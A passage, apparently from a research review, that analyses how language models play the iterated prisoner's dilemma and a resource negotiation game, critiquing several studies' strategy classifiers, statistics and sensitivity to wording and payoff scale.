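| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | WSLS | Grim |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

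Claude's answers fit four different strategies in the same game, including Forgiver in the original version. The sentence about maximizing points is especially revealing because it adds little to the original instructions, which already said that the final reward was the total number of points.

### Earlier models

In a 2025 study that Pal and colleagues review, Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 played much like grim in ten-round games. GPT-4 kept this pattern when the researchers renamed the moves or replaced points with dollars or coins. It would return to cooperation if told that the other player could make mistakes. This exception is sensible because grim does badly when mistakes happen.

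GPT-4 also defected in every round if the instructions gave a probability of the game ending, however small. GPT-4o kept cooperating in the same situation, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had several older models compete against ten classic strategies, including WSLS, and estimated how often each model cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD. In Pal and colleagues' summary, Claude was forgiving, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, and OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative.

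These estimates come from real games, which is an advantage over answers to hypothetical questions. But the models could see up to 20 earlier rounds, so each estimate averages over many histories. After mutual defection, a model might cooperate with a usually friendly opponent but not with a hostile one, so its average would depend on which opponents it had played.

### Training a classifier to name the strategy

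In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to infer players' strategies from records of their games. The training data came from simulated players who followed unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat or WSLS, with each round recorded as the previous outcome followed by the player's next move. They then applied the best classifier to games between language models.

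That classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. It classified strategies correctly about 94 per cent of the time when the simulated players made mistakes in 5 per cent of their moves.

The researchers kept only the games in which the classifier gave a single strategy a probability above 90 per cent. WSLS made up the following shares of the resulting labels:

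| Model | Share labeled WSLS |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6% |
| Mistral Large | 24.3% |

These shares are difficult to interpret because Huynh and colleagues gave each record every label that fit it. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four rules, including WSLS, so such a record adds one label to each of the three. A model that always cooperated with a cooperative partner would therefore get a WSLS share of one third. Only Llama's share is clearly higher, and the article's conclusion describes Llama as frequently defecting unconditionally, which does not match the article's own figures.

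Han and colleagues, many of them from the same team, used a more careful version of the method with newer models. Their classifier chose freely among the four rules only when none fit a record exactly. It correctly classified 98.5 per cent of simulated players, and 93.6 per cent in a separate test that included mistakes.

Of the WSLS labels, 97.1 per cent went to records that no rule fit exactly. At the highest stakes, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano each broke the nearest rule in about two of their ten moves. If both players had chosen every move by coin toss, each would have broken its nearest rule in a little over three. These models therefore fit the four rules only slightly better than chance.

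### Strategies the classifier does not know

Neither strategy frequency estimation nor a classifier can show that a player's strategy is missing from its list. The classifier's accuracy is measured on simulated players who all follow one of the four listed rules, so it does not apply to players who follow any other rule.

Two of the clearest strategies in Pal and colleagues' experiment, Claude's Forgiver and GPT-4o's grim, are not among the four rules. Suppose a Forgiver meets an unconditional defector. It cooperates, defects after the other player exploits it, cooperates again after the mutual defection, and keeps alternating. A WSLS player would make exactly the same moves, because the two rules differ only after the player has exploited a cooperator, which never happens in this game. The check for exact matches would therefore wrongly label the Forgiver as WSLS, the only one of the four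 rules that fits perfectly.

A grim player in the same game cooperates once and then always defects, exactly as tit-for-tat would. A label assigned with high confidence can still be wrong in either way, because nothing in the record conflicts with it. Adding Forgiver and grim to the list of strategies would at least show that the record is ambiguous.

### Stakes and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's incentives unchanged. Han and colleagues used ten such multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of rounds with one multiplier and 91 per cent with another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37 and 45 per cent.

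The labels also changed as the payoffs grew, from unconditional defection toward unconditional cooperation for GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok, and from unconditional cooperation toward tit-for-tat and WSLS for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This change of units should not have affected a model that was following a rule based on the game's incentives.

The evidence on language is much weaker because Huynh and colleagues' article contradicts itself. The main text reports the most unconditional defection in Arabic and links WSLS with English and Chinese, while the appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English and links WSLS with French. We can't use either account without knowing which is right.

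Han and colleagues found that the effect of the payoff scale varied at least twofold between languages for every model. But the Arabic and Chinese instructions listed penalties and then told the model to maximize its reward, so the difference may come from this confusing wording.

Confusion about penalties could also explain the study's strangest result. The instructions told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told that they were selfish. The penalties were as follows:

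| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Player chooses B** | 10 | 2 |

Since these are penalties, A is the selfish choice and B is the cooperative one. If a model reads the numbers as rewards, it still faces a prisoner's dilemma, but B becomes the selfish choice and A the cooperative one. B earns more whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. A selfish model would then choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation.

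Such a model could also get the wrong strategy label. If it followed WSLS under its own interpretation of the game, it would choose A after both players made the same move and B after they made different moves. The researchers would code that as (0, 1, 1, 0), the opposite of WSLS.

This explanation is untested, and it cannot apply to every model at every payoff scale, because Claude and Gemini followed the instruction in the expected direction when the payoffs were larger. But Huynh and colleagues suspected the same kind of error in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to maximize its penalties in Vietnamese when the numbers were small. Asking the models which outcome they would prefer would be an easy way to test the explanation.

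### Measuring the resemblance directly

Han and colleagues also measured how moves depended on the last round without using labels. They combined the four cooperation probabilities into three numbers:

- **Reciprocity** = (CC + DC − CD − DD)/2, which compares cooperation after the other player cooperated with cooperation after they defected.
- **Persistence** = (CC + CD − DC − DD)/2, which measures the tendency to repeat one's own move.
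- **Matching** = (CC + DD − CD − DC)/2, which compares cooperation after both players made the same move with cooperation after they made different moves.

Tit-for-tat scores 1 for reciprocity and 0 for the other two, while WSLS scores 1 for matching and 0 for the others. Applying the formulas to Pal and colleagues' original experiment gives these results:

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
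|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini are about equally close to WSLS but depart from it in opposite ways. GPT-5 stops exploiting a cooperator more often than WSLS does, and Gemini cooperates less often than WSLS after mutual defection. Describing both as "similar to WSLS" hides this difference.

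In Han and colleagues' games, persistence was higher than reciprocity for all five models. They conclude that the models' moves depended more on their own last move than on the other player's. However, their figures combine games in which the model was told to be cooperative with games in which it was told to be selfish. If half the players always cooperated and half always defected, the combined figures would show perfect persistence even though no player was reacting to its own last move. Calculating the three numbers separately for each instruction would show how much of the persistence remains.

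### Classic opponents and sudden changes

Language models can respond to defecting opponents in ways that never appear when two cooperative models play each other. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round.

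The models did about as well as the best classic strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to settle into cooperation with cooperative opponents and to defect more against hostile ones. Singh and colleagues describe them as nice, easily provoked and generous, which also describes generous tit-for-tat. These traits do not show how close the models were to WSLS, because the traits combine rounds that followed the model's own cooperation with rounds that followed its own defection.

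In some games, the opponent's strategy also changed partway through. When a cooperative opponent turned hostile, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. If the new strategy was to always defect, the recovery does not show good adaptation, because cooperating with a constant defector only loses points.

Ten people who played under similar conditions took 5.4 rounds on average to adjust to a change of opponent, compared with 3.7 for the best model. The article's abstract says that models adapt at least as well as people, but its introduction says that they adapt worse. The article also says that people cooperated more than the model after the change, but its table shows cooperation rates of 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the model. With so few participants, the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

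Anwar and Georgalos's larger experiment gives a better idea of how a model plays against people. When the two sides could not chat, GPT-5.2's play mostly resembled tit-for-tat.

### Win-stay, lose-shift in a negotiation

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, looked for WSLS in a more complicated setting. Two models shared a supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold, and each had private projects that needed particular combinations. In each of four rounds, each model could send up to five messages, and then both submitted their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything.

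The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They reported a win-stay rate of 51.5 per cent and a lose-shift rate of 84.3 per cent in games where the projects stayed the same.

Both figures describe the two models as a pair. A pair "stays" if each model exactly repeats its purchases from the previous round, and "shifts" otherwise. If each model repeated its purchases 70 per cent of the time regardless of the result, the pair would stay only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time.

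The definitions of winning and losing also overlap. A round counts as a win if the models did not ask for too much, and as a loss if they did not reach the highest possible joint reward. Many rounds meet both conditions. A pair cannot follow both halves of the rule after such a round, because staying raises the win-stay rate and lowers the lose-shift rate, while shifting does the reverse.

We would also expect a high shift rate by chance when there are many options. In the researchers' example of the rules, a model could buy at most two kinds of resource on a budget of 18. The resources cost 1, 1.5 and 3 each, with supplies of 10, 10 and 6. That allows 174 different purchases, including buying nothing, and 174² = 30,276 combinations for the pair. Two models choosing at random would shift after more than 99.99 per cent of losses.

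As in rock-paper-scissors, the players' overall rates of staying and shifting are a better comparison than random choice. The pairs repeated their purchases in 46.5 per cent of all rounds and shifted in the other 53.5 per cent. Their lose-shift rate of 84.3 per cent is well above their overall rate of shifting, so results did affect their choices. Their win-stay rate of 51.5 per cent is only slightly above their overall rate of staying.

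Most of the evidence that the models react to failure comes from rounds in which they had asked for too much. They repeated their purchases after only 0.6 per cent of these rounds. This may be simple error correction, since the same purchases would certainly have earned nothing again.

After rounds that were merely suboptimal, the pairs repeated their purchases 29.2 per cent of the time. The models may not have known that these rounds counted as losses, because each saw its own reward but not its partner's and so could not always tell whether the joint reward was as high as possible. Yao and colleagues compare the overall pattern to the Pavlov strategy, but Pavlov players respond to their own payoffs, and these measures do not use individual payoffs.

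When the researchers revealed both sides' projects to one pair of models at the start, the rate of repeating these improvable purchases rose from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent, apparently because the models settled on a plan early and did not reconsider it.

### A rule, a recitation or a reaction to wording?

A model could produce a WSLS-like pattern by applying a rule to the payoffs, by recognizing the prisoner's dilemma and repeating a strategy from its training data, or by reacting to particular words. Disguising the game with a new story or new names for the moves can help distinguish these explanations. A model that applies a rule to the payoffs should play the same way in the disguised game. If the model relies on recognizing the game, the pattern should weaken as the game becomes harder to recognize.

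The studies disguised the game to different degrees. Singh and colleagues named it in their instructions, and Han and colleagues used an almost equally obvious story about a criminal interrogation. Pal and colleagues labeled the options with neutral letters, but a model might still recognize the well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They also always used L for cooperation and listed it first in the instructions, so a preference for that letter or for the first option would have looked like cooperation.

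The results so far are mixed. In Akata and colleagues' study, GPT-4 kept its pattern of play when the names were changed, which is evidence that it was not reacting to those particular words. GPT-4o gave nearly exact WSLS answers with unfamiliar payoffs, so it did not need the famous ones. It could still have recognized the game from its structure and recited a strategy, but that would not explain why it stopped giving those answers when the cost of cooperating rose from 1 to 2.

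The strongest case is for sensitivity to wording. A sentence about maximizing points changed most models' strategies even though the task was essentially the same, and multiplying the payoffs changed cooperation even though the incentives were exactly the same. A model might still follow a consistent rule within one version of the instructions and a different rule in another.

None of these studies tested how a model responds to all four outcomes in both a recognizable and a well-disguised version of the same game. Such a test would need to swap the letters, change the story and use unfamiliar payoffs with the same incentives. It would also need larger models, because three of the newest here, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are small versions that may recognize fewer disguised games than larger ones.
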